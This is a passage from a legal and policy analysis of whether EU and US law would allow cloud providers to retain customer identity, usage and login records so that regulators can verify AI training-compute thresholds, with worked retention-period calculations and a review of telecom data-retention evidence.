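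The main weakness of the argument for a size threshold is that the Court in Tele2 wanted evidence that the people selected were likely to have at least an indirect link with serious crime. A customer with 5,000 chips has a link with AI training, which is lawful. If the purpose of the law is to fight crime, size alone probably fails the Court's test, just as a law could not target everyone who makes long phone calls. If the purpose is to supervise large training runs, size is close to an ideal criterion, but the Court has never said whether supervision can justify keeping sensitive data. A threshold therefore works best for the less revealing records.

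Member states' practical objections to targeted retention apply less to cloud computing than to phones. They told the Council of the EU that networks cannot easily confine retention to a chosen area, and that targeting based on past crime figures would miss first-time offenders. Cloud retention could target large customers, whom a provider's billing system already identifies whether or not they have a criminal record. Member states also objected that criminals would use other people's identities or move outside the targeted group. This problem applies to cloud computing too, because a developer can split a project among accounts.

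Lowering the threshold to catch such splitting would not immediately bring in ordinary people. If the invented company divided its 5,000 chips among 20 accounts, each account would have 250 chips and cost about $1.3 million over 90 days. A threshold just low enough to catch all 20 accounts would still be 250 times the researcher's usage. The company would need 5,000 accounts to make each one look like the researcher's.

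How a law measures the threshold also affects how much it requires providers to keep. If the threshold is based on total computation, a provider cannot know at the outset which customers will cross it. The company in the example crosses 10^25 FLOP on day 58. If the provider deletes logins after 30 days, the logins from the first four weeks are gone by then. To preserve them, a law would have to require the provider to keep every customer's logins for longer. A threshold based on the number of chips a customer rents at one time avoids this, because the provider knows that number when it signs the contract.

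### The data protection board and the business exemption

A group of experts set up by EU institutions proposed retention duties for present and future "data handlers", meaning providers of any kind whose records might serve as electronic evidence. In *Statement 5/2024 on the Recommendations of the High-Level Group* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) warned that such blanket duties could apply to almost every online service and cause widespread surveillance. The board found it difficult to imagine how such a law could meet the Charter's requirements.

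Compute providers would fall within the experts' definition, which seems to be modeled on the e-Evidence Regulation. That regulation covers companies that store or otherwise process data for their users. The board also criticized the experts for offering no statistics or other objective evidence that the measures were needed, and it cited a European Parliament analysis that found no measurable effect of retention on crime rates.

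These objections are strong against a duty that covers all cloud customers but weaker against one that covers a few dozen corporate customers, because the board's main concern was the range of people and data that a law would cover. But the board did not endorse a narrower duty for compute providers in its statement, and a legislator would still have to produce the evidence that the board found missing.

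Industry would limit the retention duty by type of provider. BSA (2025), a software industry group, wants the EU to exclude cloud services altogether and limit retention to electronic communications companies. Microsoft proposes a less sweeping exemption for business-to-business providers, and González Vidal and Mildebrath report that it might also cover small companies.

There are good reasons for such an exemption in a law about serious crime. An authority that wants a company's records can usually ask the company, and a cloud provider that sells to businesses may know little about their individual employees. Microsoft's *Protecting privacy as a fundamental right while supporting transatlantic data flows* (2026) reports that the company went to court in 2014 over a secret FBI attempt to get information about a business customer's account, and that the FBI withdrew its request. Compelled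 retention would give authorities more records to request from providers without their customers' knowledge.

For AI oversight, though, the exemption would exclude the wrong customers. A provider's records are meant to check what a developer reports about itself, so asking the developer instead defeats the purpose. The exemption would also cover records about companies, which the Charter protects least, while leaving in place duties on providers that serve individuals. Some governments want to go in the opposite direction. In comments compiled by the Council of the EU, one member state asked that the minimum data companies must store include user data, including payment data. A threshold would serve both privacy and oversight better than either position.

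### How the aim changes what a provider may keep

A government might want old compute records to protect national security, to investigate crime or to enforce safety rules for AI. The CJEU's graded system allows a different scope of retention for each aim.

**National security** allows the most retention, and could justify a temporary order to keep even linked login records on all customers if a state faced a genuine threat that was present or foreseeable. Evidence that a hostile government was using rented chips in the country to prepare an attack might be enough. A general concern that someone may one day train a dangerous model probably would not be, since even the general risk of serious crime is not enough. Most member states also want any future EU retention law to leave national security to them, so it is an unlikely basis for an EU-wide duty.

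Fighting serious crime could justify keeping identity records and connection addresses on all customers, but full login records only on a group chosen by objective criteria. But the most likely question about an old training run is whether its developer crossed a compute threshold without reporting it. The AI Act punishes developers of general-purpose models with administrative fines, so in that case the authorities would not be investigating a crime.

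**Product safety** fits that question best and supports the least retention. The GDPR recognizes regulatory supervision as an aim, but the Court has not said how it ranks against fighting crime. If it ranks lower, it can probably justify only interferences that are not serious, such as keeping the names of large customers and their chip-hours. Those are the records an official would need to check a developer's figure.

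The aim for which data is kept also limits its later use. If the Court's rule against using retained data for a less important aim extends to compute records, police investigating a serious crime could ask for records that a provider kept under a product safety law. Under the same rule, the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, could not use logins that a provider had kept only for national security. A legislator who overstated the aim to collect more data would therefore produce records that the safety regulator could not use.

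### When US law requires the records

A European data center may also face retention duties under US law. Suppose US law required a US company with a data center in Frankfurt to keep identity and login records on all its customers for five years. No US rule in force goes this far, though the November 2026 export rule does require some data centers to examine who owns their customers. To keep the personal data in those records, the company would need a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR.

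A US regulation does not create a legal obligation under Article 6 of the GDPR, even if breaking it carries heavy penalties, because under Article 6(3) only EU or member state law can do so. Consent would rarely be valid, since customers who must agree to rent a chip are not choosing freely. Contractual necessity would not justify keeping five-year-old logins, because a provider does not need them to perform its contract.

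That leaves "legitimate interests", which requires a company to weigh its own interests against those of the person whose data it holds. Google already relies on this ground for much of its service data, including the data it uses for security. A US provider has an interest in avoiding penalties at home. But in *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in helping the police detect and prosecute crime, because that aim is unrelated to its business.

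How much the provider can keep probably depends on whether it is protecting itself or collecting evidence for others. It could justify keeping proof that it checked who owned the company renting 5,000 chips, because it may have to defend that transaction, but it would find it hard to justify keeping five years of a French researcher's logins in case the US government wanted them.

The conflict is serious only for individuals' usage records and everyone's logins. The GDPR does not protect the 5,000-chip company's usage totals as long as they do not identify anyone, so the provider can keep them for as long as US law requires. National tax laws in Europe generally require companies to keep invoices for several years, and those laws do provide a legal basis under Article 6.

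Separately, the US CLOUD Act can require American providers to give US authorities data that they control, even when they store it abroad. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a demand from a foreign court or agency is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, though the provider may have other lawful grounds for a transfer. A&O Shearman's *EDPB calls for alignment between GDPR and EU digital legislation* reports that the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on such demands in December 2024. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which Microsoft has defended in court, makes it easier to send personal data to participating US companies, but it does not give a provider a reason to keep data that it would otherwise have to delete.

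Distrust of US access has also shaped a separate EU proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act of June 3, 2026. According to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026), American providers could not meet its sovereignty standards for sensitive government work because of the CLOUD Act. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a European Parliament briefing, reports that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory. An EU law that required the same records as the US one would remove the conflict over legal grounds, but it would itself have to pass the Charter test.

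### What a law could probably require

The table applies the rulings to each kind of record. Every entry is an inference and assumes clear rules on access, security and deletion.

| Record | Duty covering all customers | Duty covering only very large customers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity records | Probably lawful for fighting crime; harder to justify for AI safety alone | Probably lawful, including for AI safety |
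| Monthly usage totals | Probably lawful for companies; doubtful for individuals | Probably lawful, including for AI safety |
| Hourly usage records | Doubtful, because they can track individuals and small teams | Probably lawful if hourly detail serves a specific need |
| Access logs linking names, addresses and times | Probably unlawful, except under a temporary national security order | Arguable for serious crime; probably unlawful for AI safety alone |

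Identity records have the firmest support because the Court has already accepted general retention of names and contact details. That support does not automatically cover the passport copies, home addresses and identity numbers that Egan and Heim wanted providers to collect for every owner and key employee. In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the Court struck down public access to registers of companies' owners because it exposed the owners' personal and financial details. The ruling left the registers in place, which suggests that the Court objects less to collecting owners' names than to exposing them.

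The main difficulty with keeping an individual's monthly totals is showing that it is necessary. A bill for one chip reveals little about the researcher, but it is also no use to anyone looking for a training run thousands of times larger. Companies' totals raise so few Charter problems that a legislator could set their retention period mainly by how long they remain useful.

How a court would rule on access logs is least certain. It might let a safety regulator obtain them for a few large customers if it emphasized their professional character and single destination, but not if it emphasized what a year of logins reveals about an engineer. A provider could reduce the risk by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately, and Advocate General Szpunar's pending proposal would make this more valuable if the judges adopted it. An investigator who only wants to know how much computation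 a customer used doesn't need the logs.

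## How far back an investigation of a training run must look

How long usage records stay useful depends on how long training runs last and, more importantly, on how much time passes before anyone asks about a run. There are fairly good figures for the length of runs up to about 2024, but no good measurements of the delay.

### What an investigator has to prove

If an official suspects that a developer trained a model above a compute threshold without reporting it, the official has to establish who ran the computation, how large it was, and when and where it took place.

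| Point to prove | Records that prove it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Identity records, contract and payments; access logs if several parties shared the account | The customer was a reseller or a front |
| How much | Usage records for the whole run | Some entries are gone, or part of the use was not training |
| When | Dated usage records | A monthly total does not show the day a run began |
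| Where | The data-center location in the usage records | The developer spread the run over several sites or providers |

Deleting records makes some of these points harder to establish than others. One surviving invoice can identify the customer, and one surviving entry can place the chips in Malaysia. But the amount of computation is calculated by adding up the entries, so every deleted entry lowers the total. Investigators can often still trace who was responsible for an incident, a use that Heim and colleagues had in mind, when most of the records are gone, but they may need nearly all of them to check whether a training run crossed a threshold.

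A total can also be too high because it includes work other than the final run. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, which draws on press reports, experiments took up most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024.

The period an investigation must cover may also be longer than the main training run. California's SB 53 counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The recitals of the EU's AI Act also mention the computation used to generate synthetic training data. If a developer generates its synthetic data in January, trains from March to May and fine-tunes in August, the relevant records cover eight months.

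### The retention condition

Suppose the provider counts the retention period for each usage record from the day it creates the record. The entry for the first day of the run is then the first to go. The provider still has the complete set only if:

retention period ≥ length of the run + detection lag

The detection lag is the time between the end of the run and an investigator's first request for its records. The formula assumes that the request stops the records from being deleted. Under the US export rules it does, even if the request is informal. Elsewhere an investigator may need a judge's approval first, and the wait has to be added to the lag. A 2020 study for the European Commission found that approval in Portugal sometimes took weeks, and that phone companies could have deleted the data by then.

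For a worked example, take a developer that trains a model with just over 10^26 FLOP on 32,768 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40 percent utilization:

10^26 ÷ (32,768 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 7.6 million seconds ≈ 88 days

The provider deletes usage records after 365 days, and an official asks for them 300 days after the run ended. By then the entry for the first day would be 388 days old. The provider has deleted the first 23 days of the run and still has the last 65:

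65 ÷ 88.3 × 10^26 ≈ 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP

A run that crossed the Californian threshold now appears to have stayed about a quarter below it. The next table shows the same calculation for other retention periods and delays.

| Retention period | Asked after 30 days | Asked after 300 days | Asked after 700 days | Last chance to find everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 6.8 × 10^25 | Nothing | Nothing | Less than 2 days after the run |
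| 365 days | 10^26 | 7.4 × 10^25 | Nothing | About 9 months after |
| 730 days | 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^25 | About 21 months after |

If records are kept for 90 days, they start to disappear almost as soon as the run ends, so an official would have to be watching already. Keeping them for one year is enough if an official hears of the run within nine months.

An investigator might notice that records are missing, because the surviving entries would begin at full capacity on the oldest date the provider keeps, and rentals don't normally start at full capacity. If the contract has survived and gives a starting date, the investigator can estimate the number of missing days. But the developer could answer that the chips stood idle for three weeks while its engineers set up the cluster, and the provider's usage records would contain nothing to disprove it. To reach 10^26 FLOP in the 65 days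 still on record, the chips would have needed 54 percent utilization.

A partial record is still enough when the run was far above the threshold. The same 65 days of records account for more than seven times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Nine days of records would prove that this developer had passed it, so the official could ask as late as 356 days after the run. The company with 5,000 chips needs 58 of its 90 days to reach 10^25, so an official who asked more than 307 days after the rental would find too few records to prove that it had passed the threshold.

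If the retention period instead starts when the rental ends, it only has to be as long as the detection lag, however long the run was. A running total kept after the daily entries are deleted would also help, as would an early preservation order.

### How long training runs last

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. It found slower growth, 1.2-fold a year since 2010, among notable AI models of all kinds, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing model. The notable models include a language model from 2010 that trained for three weeks and an image model from 2011 that trained for about four hours.

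By 2024 the largest training runs took about three months. A researcher from the group, commenting on the LessWrong post *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, wrote that recent large runs often took up to 90 days and gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example. The 88-day run above is therefore realistic for 2024 but may be short for a leading model in 2026.

There is probably a limit to how long training runs will get, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a developer that starts later with better ones can overtake one that started long before. Epoch AI estimates that extending a run beyond about nine months is not worthwhile. On current trends, it expected leading developers to reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. The date depends heavily on how fast runs lengthen. Going from 90 days to nine months takes a little over three years if run length grows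 1.4-fold a year, but six years if it grows 1.2-fold.

A nine-month run would use up most of a one-year retention period. An official would have about three months after it ended to ask for the records, compared with nine months in the worked example.

Epoch AI points out that once runs stop getting longer, developers may use more chips at once or distribute a run across more clusters. If those clusters belong to different providers, an investigator has to add up several sets of records, and the total will be incomplete as soon as the provider with the shortest retention period starts deleting its records. Recent figures on run length are less certain than older ones because developers of leading models seldom publish a run's start and end dates.

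### How long discovery takes

The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 condition, or of learning that a model will meet it. If the developer complies, the Commission can request the cloud provider's records while they are still recent. A long retention period matters mainly for developers that don't notify the Commission, and there are no statistics on how long their runs stay hidden.

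The first public sign of a run is often the release of the model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023, about seven months later. If the run in the worked example had the same gap and the provider kept records for a year, an official who first heard of the model at its release would have between seven and twelve weeks to ask for a complete set of records. GPT-4 is only one model, and an old one, and the usual gap may be shorter now that developers release models more often. But a developer can also use a model internally and never release it. Officials would then depend on an employee who speaks up, a leak or an accident to learn about the run.

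The closest comparisons are cases involving restricted chips, although none gives a detection lag in the strict sense. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had helped Chinese firms get around export controls. Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted. About two years passed between the company's start and the news of the inquiry, but officials had started work before the news came out. The reported inquiry concerned who was getting the chips, rather than a training run with a known end date.

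Two prosecutions give somewhat firmer dates. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. One alleged fraud took place in 2023, about 14 to 26 months before the charges, and the other in 2024. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty over exporting and trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The announcement came 14 months after the first of these exports or attempts and seven months after the last.

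In both prosecutions the investigators must have asked for documents well before the public heard of the case, so the gaps overstate the lag. But the gaps also cover only schemes that officials discovered. Smuggling leaves more traces than renting does. Chips that cross a border appear in shipping papers, and an inspector can check whether they are where the buyer said they would be. After a rental ends, another customer uses the same chips. The US restriction on remote access dates from November 2026 and is too recent to have produced any cases.

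With so little evidence, the most that anyone can do is work out the retention period for a range of assumptions.

| Length of run | Official asks one month after the run | Seven months after, at release | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 10 months | 27 months |
| 9 months | 10 months | 16 months | 33 months |

The one-year period that most member states want for telecom data would cover a three-month run discovered when the model is released, but not a nine-month one. The choice between one year and three depends almost entirely on the lag between a run and its discovery, which can't be estimated from limitation periods.

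### How old phone data are when police ask for them

The only large body of statistics on how old records are when investigators request them comes from police requests for telecom data. The European Commission's 2011 evaluation of the Data Retention Directive gives figures for 2008 from nine member states.

| Age at first request | Fixed telephony | Mobile telephony | Internet data | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
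| Under 3 months | 61% | 70% | 56% | 67% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28% | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 11% | 18% | 12% |
| Over 1 year | 3% | 1% | 7% | 2% |

The figures of 70 and 90 percent given earlier are rounded from the exact sums in this table, 67 and 86 percent. Based on these figures, six months at first seems plenty for compute records too.

However, police cannot obtain data that a company has deleted. The evaluation lists retention periods of a year or less for six of the nine countries, including six months for Cyprus. In those countries, the share of requests for data over a year old was bound to be close to zero, even if police wanted older data.

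Failed requests don't reveal the missing demand either, because investigators who know that the data are gone tend not to ask. In a survey for the Commission's 2020 study, most police and prosecutors said that fewer than a fifth of their requests failed, usually because the company no longer had the data. The Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties group, argues that missing data hardly mattered, citing an analysis of case files from before Germany had mandatory retention in which only about 2 percent of requests demonstrably failed because of deletion. But in interviews for a 2011 study of what happened after Germany's retention law was struck down, whose conclusions are available in English as Max Planck Institute (2022), officers said that in cybercrime cases they often made no request if they thought the retention period was over. Other authorities rushed to get an order before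 the data disappeared, and may have made more requests than before. Short retention periods therefore reduce the number of requests for old data and may increase the number for recent data.

This cannot be the whole explanation, though. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that figures by age of data were available to the 2020 study only for Estonia and Germany, and that most requests in both countries were for data up to six months old. That is to be expected in Germany, which did not enforce a retention duty. But Estonian companies had to keep data for a year, so the police there could have asked for older records and mostly did not. Recent data are probably the most useful for ordinary police work.

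Investigating a hidden training run is closer to the situations in which the evaluation says police needed older data than to a phone theft, which the victim reports the same day. Those situations include complex financial crime, which often comes to light only after several months, and investigations of organized groups, where police look for a pattern over time. Cross-border cases were also slow, because a judge in one country had to write to the authorities in another. They made up less than 1 percent of telecom requests in 2008, but a compute case would commonly involve chips in one country, a customer in a second and an investigator in a third.

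Late reporting had the same effect in Germany. The officers interviewed there said victims tend to report phishing and internet fraud late, and the Max Planck Institute observed that the authorities usually control neither when an offense happens nor when they hear of it. An unreported training run may have no victim who could report it.

The telecom figures also measure something slightly different, because a detective may need only a single call from the night of a burglary. To add up the computing used in a training run, an official needs entries from the whole run. If the request comes six months after a three-month run ends, the first entry is already nine months old. Even if officials discovered training runs as fast as police discover crimes, the retention period would have to be longer by the length of the run.

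### Whether retention helps at all

The argument so far assumes that investigators solve more cases when the records exist. Researchers could test this in Germany, where a retention law took effect in 2008 and the Federal Constitutional Court annulled it on March 2, 2010. After the annulment, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law looked for gaps in protection. They interviewed investigators, prosecutors and judges, asked phone companies what they still stored, and examined how clearance rates, the share of recorded offenses that police solve, changed from 1987 to 2010. They also compared German results with those of Austria, which had no retention at the time, and Switzerland, which had used it for about ten years.

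The researchers found no change in clearance rates that they could connect with retention for any of the offenses they examined. Rates in 2008, when the retained data were generally available, did not stand out from those before and after. Switzerland did not solve systematically more crimes than Germany in 2009. The researchers also reviewed homicides that the federal police had listed as examples of the harm done by missing data. Three of these cases had led to convictions within a year.

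This is weaker evidence against retention than it may seem. Albrecht (2012) explained in *Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung*, a summary for a parliamentary committee, that the researchers had no control group and could not test the effect directly. Police record so many offenses, and use traffic data in so few of them, that only a drastic fall in clearance rates would have been visible. For internet crime, there was also hardly any period with retention to compare, because an interim order of the Constitutional Court had blocked almost all access to the retained data for such offenses while the law was in force.

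The investigators considered past traffic data indispensable. They wanted companies to keep the data for six months and did not think preservation orders were an adequate substitute. They saw the worst gap in internet cases, which one investigator compared to road traffic without license plates. Investigators have an interest in having more data, but their account is compatible with the statistics, because retained records can decide individual cases without changing a national clearance rate. The Max Planck Institute did not rule out that possibility.

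The 2026 study of 11 member states examined crime rates instead. *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023), an earlier version with 12 countries, describes its design. The two economists collected crime figures for 147 regions. Countries introduced retention in different years, so the economists could compare regions where a law had just taken effect with regions that did not have one yet, a method called difference-in-differences. They adjusted for income, unemployment, age, education and population density, and checked that crime in the two groups had moved in parallel before the laws took effect.

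Total recorded crime did not change significantly in the year a retention law took effect. It was about 5 percent lower after one year than it would otherwise have been, 8 percent lower after two and 10 percent lower after three. When countries abolished retention, crime rose by 2 percent in the same year and then stayed about 4 percent higher. For violent crime, the groups had already diverged before the laws took effect, so that comparison was weak evidence of their effect. The University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026) reports that, in the published version, property crime fell by 7 to 8 percent two years after retention was introduced and violent crime did not change significantly. Clearance rates rose only slightly, which supports deterrence as the main explanation. Maennig warned that the effect might wear off as offenders found new methods.

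Crime moved in opposite directions when laws took effect and when they ended, which supports the study's finding. But the result depends on the statistical method. With the standard estimator, Maennig and Wilhelm found that retention slightly increased crime. They had good reason to distrust this, because when laws start at different times the standard estimator can count some effects with the wrong sign, and nearly half of its weights in their data were negative. When they used the newer estimator without assuming that each region followed its own long-term trend, the estimated fall in crime after three years was 6 percent instead of 10. The study's estimates are probably also less precise than reported. Parliaments and courts change retention laws for a whole country at once, so the 147 regions in 12 countries provide far fewer than 147 independent cases.

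Patrick Breyer, a German opponent of retention and one of the two brothers in the prepaid SIM card case, cites a comparison of crime statistics that found no significant effect on crime or clearance rates in any member state. In Austria, for example, the clearance rate rose from 44 percent in 2015 to 52.5 percent in 2018, after retention had ended. Simple comparisons cannot separate the effect of ending retention from everything else that changed in Austria in those years, while the Hamburg study is at least an attempt to do so. It seems reasonable to think that retention prevents some property crime, but not to put much trust in the exact percentage.

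For compute records, the more serious limitation is that neither study tested how long the data should be kept. Maennig and Wilhelm recorded only whether a country had a retention law in a given year, so six months in one country counted the same as two years in another. Their deterrence finding is also hard to apply to AI developers, because it concerns large numbers of thieves and fraudsters, who seem to have noticed only gradually that the law had changed. A developer that can spend $160 million on chips, roughly the price of the run in the worked example, has lawyers who read the provider's retention terms before signing. Some of the German investigators worried that technically skilled offenders would exploit differences between phone companies' retention practices. A developer with something to hide could likewise choose the provider that deletes records soonest.

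## Deletion schedules that keep the evidence an investigation needs

If every provider had to keep records for the same minimum period, a developer would gain nothing by choosing the one that deletes records soonest. But a minimum long enough to catch most hidden training runs would leave providers with years of records about customers who had done nothing unusual. A deletion schedule can reduce this problem by removing detail early and keeping only the few figures an investigator is likely to need.

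### What an extra month of records costs

A provider that always holds the last 12 months of records can lose four times as many in a single theft as one that holds the last three months. Between April 14 and April 25, 2024, thieves copied call and text records from AT&T, a US phone company, according to its securities filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024). According to AT&T's *Unlawful access of customer data* (2024), the records covered nearly all its mobile customers and dated from May 1 to October 31, 2022, and from one later day, January 2, 2023. When they were copied, the newest records were more than 15 months old and the oldest were almost two years old.

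If AT&T had deleted these copies after 15 months, the thieves would have found none of them. The odd selection of dates, six months and then a single day, suggests that someone had copied the records for a particular task and never deleted them. A deletion schedule therefore has to cover copies as well as the main archive. Krebs on Security (2024), a security news site, reports that only a username and password protected the database on another company's cloud platform, so the thieves did not have to break any encryption.

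The stolen files listed the phone numbers each customer had been in contact with, how many calls or texts there were, and the total length of calls per day or month, but not names or the times of calls. A spokesperson told The Record, a news site, that this was "aggregated metadata". But in a letter to AT&T, members of the U.S. Senate (2024) pointed out that it is easy to find the name behind a phone number, and that the data included some locations. Totals can still be sensitive when they connect two people. A compute provider's totals connect a customer only to the provider, so a similar theft would reveal less about anyone's private life and more about companies' plans.

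The harm to business plans probably fades with time. A rival who learned that a laboratory had doubled its chips could guess that a new model was coming, but the figure would be much less useful after the model's release. Even a short retention period exposes the most useful figures, and each extra month adds older, less useful ones. Login records don't lose their sensitivity in the same way, because an engineer's long absence two years ago may be as private as one last month.

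A provider can store one entry per chip per hour for the 88-day run for less than a dollar a month. With 32,768 chips, that comes to about 69 million entries, which take up 7 gigabytes at 100 bytes each.

Compliance costs more, but mostly at the start. A German government bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would make internet providers keep IP addresses for three months. It includes rough estimates from companies and trade associations, which expect an initial investment of €1 million to €2 million for a large provider and €80,000 for a small one, with running costs of about 10 percent of that. Companies that already store addresses for their own purposes might only have to keep them longer. The same is probably true of compute providers, which already measure usage for billing. The main drawback of keeping records for an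 extra month is therefore the risk to customers.

### A separate period for each kind of record

The simplest way to reduce that risk is for the provider to set separate retention periods for identity records, usage records and access logs, and to define the event that starts each period. It can then delete sensitive login records long before it deletes a company's name.

Separate retention periods work badly if they start at the wrong event. Bitkom, a German digital industry association, expects the bill's three-month period to be much longer in practice. One possible reason is that a provider must record the beginning and end of each address assignment, and a home connection may keep one address for months. If the period starts only when the assignment ends, the provider could still hold a record of an assignment that began half a year earlier. Compute rentals can last five years, so a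 schedule should count from when each usage entry is created, not from the end of the contract.

The retention periods for different records also have to be coordinated. If the provider deletes a customer's identity before the usage records, an investigator can see how much computation was used but can't tell which customer used it.

### Replacing detailed records with totals

A provider can also make its records less detailed as they age. It starts with hourly entries. When these expire, it keeps only one total per day for each type of chip and each data center. Later it deletes the daily totals too and keeps only a running total of the customer's use.

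Daily totals have to include the chip type because an hour on a newer chip represents more computation than an hour on an H100. They also have to include the data center because an investigator may need to prove where the run took place. They can omit the time of day, which removes most of what hourly records reveal about an engineer's working hours. In a one-person firm, daily totals still show when the engineer takes weekends and holidays off.

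The provider has to record a customer's running total at the end of every month, because a single total would not distinguish a company that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP a year for five years from one that used 10^25 in one large training run. If the total was 3 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of February and 1.3 × 10^26 at the end of May, the customer used 10^26 from March through May.

Once a provider deletes its detailed usage records, it can't rebuild them from totals or correct hours it added up wrongly, so it should check each total against the invoice first. Totals also hide the steady, uninterrupted use that suggests a customer is training a model. Daily totals still give some idea of this, but a monthly total could equally come from running a popular chatbot.

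### Keeping records longer above a compute threshold

Most customers never come close to a large training run, so a provider can reserve its longest retention periods for those who do. The provider tracks how much computation each customer uses and keeps a customer's records longer once the total passes a threshold, while other customers' records expire as usual.

The trigger has to come before the first records expire. The invented company with 5,000 H100s crosses 10^25 FLOP on day 58, so a provider that keeps hourly records for 90 days still has all of them then. A customer with 2,000 chips takes 145 days to get there, and by then the provider has deleted the hourly records for the first 55 days. Daily totals kept for 13 months would still cover that whole run. A customer with fewer than about 730 chips would take more than 13 months to reach the threshold, so the provider could not reconstruct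 the whole run day by day.

A developer can try to stay below the threshold by splitting its work. To keep a run of 10^26 FLOP below 10^25 at every provider, it would need more than ten unrelated providers and would have to make the chips work together across all of them. Splitting the run among accounts at one provider is easier, so the provider has to add up the computing used by accounts that share an owner or a means of payment. Resellers are harder to deal with, because the provider may keep a reseller's records for years and never have known who used the chips.

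The threshold will also cover companies that only run finished models for paying users. The provider will therefore keep a few more company totals, which is a minor drawback.

### Preservation orders

A preservation order gives investigators time to seek permission to see the records. It affects only the customers it names and does not require a general retention duty. Article 16 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, requires each party to ensure that its authorities can have stored data preserved quickly for up to 90 days. Countries may allow renewals.

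The US Stored Communications Act has a similar provision. A government agency can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request, without a judge's approval. The provision covers communications companies and services that sell computer storage or processing to the public, which probably includes most cloud companies. It might not cover a data-center operator with one or two private tenants.

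Mildebrath and González Vidal compiled the freeze periods for ten EU countries. Estonia and France set no fixed length, and the table gives the periods for the others.

| Country | General retention of traffic data | Length of a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | None | 12 months |
| Germany | Not applied | None yet; the bill allows 3 months plus 3 |
| Ireland | Up to 12 months, under a national security order | 90 days, or 72 to 96 hours in an emergency |
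| Italy | 12 or 24 months; in effect 72 for organized crime and terrorism | 90 days, up to 6 months |
| Poland | 12 months | 90 days |
| Portugal | Only with a judge's prior approval | 3 months, up to 1 year |
| Slovenia | None | 30 days, up to 60 |
| Spain | 12 months | 90 days, up to 180 |

Austria and Slovenia both rely on data that companies keep for business reasons. A freeze on deleting that data can last up to sixty days in Slovenia and six times as long in Austria. Sixty days may be too short when a judge in another country has to approve access.

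Cross-border preservation orders under the e-Evidence Regulation last 60 days and can be extended by 30. They stay in force beyond that if the authority requests the data before they expire. They are available only in criminal proceedings, so they cannot be used to enforce the AI Act's compute threshold, which is backed by administrative fines. The AI Act does not appear to let the European Commission order a compute provider to preserve its records, so a law on compute records would have to create that power.

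### The German combination of retention and freezing

The German bill combines a short retention duty with preservation orders. Teichmann (2026), a lawyer, calls this a new three-stage architecture. About 700 internet access providers would record which customer had which IP address and when, and keep these records for three months. They could not record which websites the customer visited. Phone and internet companies would have to keep other traffic data only when an authority ordered them to preserve it.

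A prosecutor could order a freeze for up to three months, and a court could extend it by up to three more. The order would require concrete signs of an offense serious enough to justify collecting the data, and the person affected would need a personal or geographical connection to the offense. The order would only stop deletion, so prosecutors would have to meet the stricter conditions for collecting the data before they could see them.

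The company would have to store frozen data separately, keep the order secret, and irreversibly delete the data after handing it over or when the order expired. The state would pay the company €25 to freeze the data for one phone number or other identifier and €20 to hand it over. The German government expects prosecutors in the German states to issue only about 1,100 orders a year, because in many domestic cases they can already collect the data directly.

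The Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), a notice from the German parliament, reports that experts at a hearing on October 7 gave very different assessments of the bill, which would require IP addresses to be kept for three months. Piratenpartei's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a press release from a small party that opposes the bill, reports some of the criticism. Niko Härting of the German Bar Association said the three-month figure was arbitrary. Jürgen Bering of the Society for Civil Rights wanted the government to show why shorter periods, faster procedures and targeted freezes would not be enough. Parliament had not voted on the bill by mid-November.

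The federal police examined about 66,000 suspected cases involving images of child abuse, most of them reported by a US reporting center. In about three-quarters of the cases, the IP address was no more than eight days old when the report arrived. Police could have traced about 85% of the cases to a connection if addresses had been kept for 14 days, and about 90% with 26 days. Keeping addresses for the remaining two months could therefore help in at most another 10% of cases.

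The government replies that these reports reach the police unusually fast, and that addresses in other investigations can be much older. This is plausible, but the government gives no comparable figures for other crimes. It has also ruled out an expiry date for the law and a separate evaluation, which would have been a way to collect them.

### When the records are already gone

The usual objection to preservation orders is that they cannot save data a company has already deleted. In a statement for a 2023 Bundestag hearing, Hackenbroch wrote that German internet providers kept IP addresses for up to seven days, for less time, or not at all. If a victim reports a fraud after two weeks, the provider has no record of the IP address to preserve. *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), a committee report from the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, cites the CJEU's concern that online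 offenses could go systematically unpunished.

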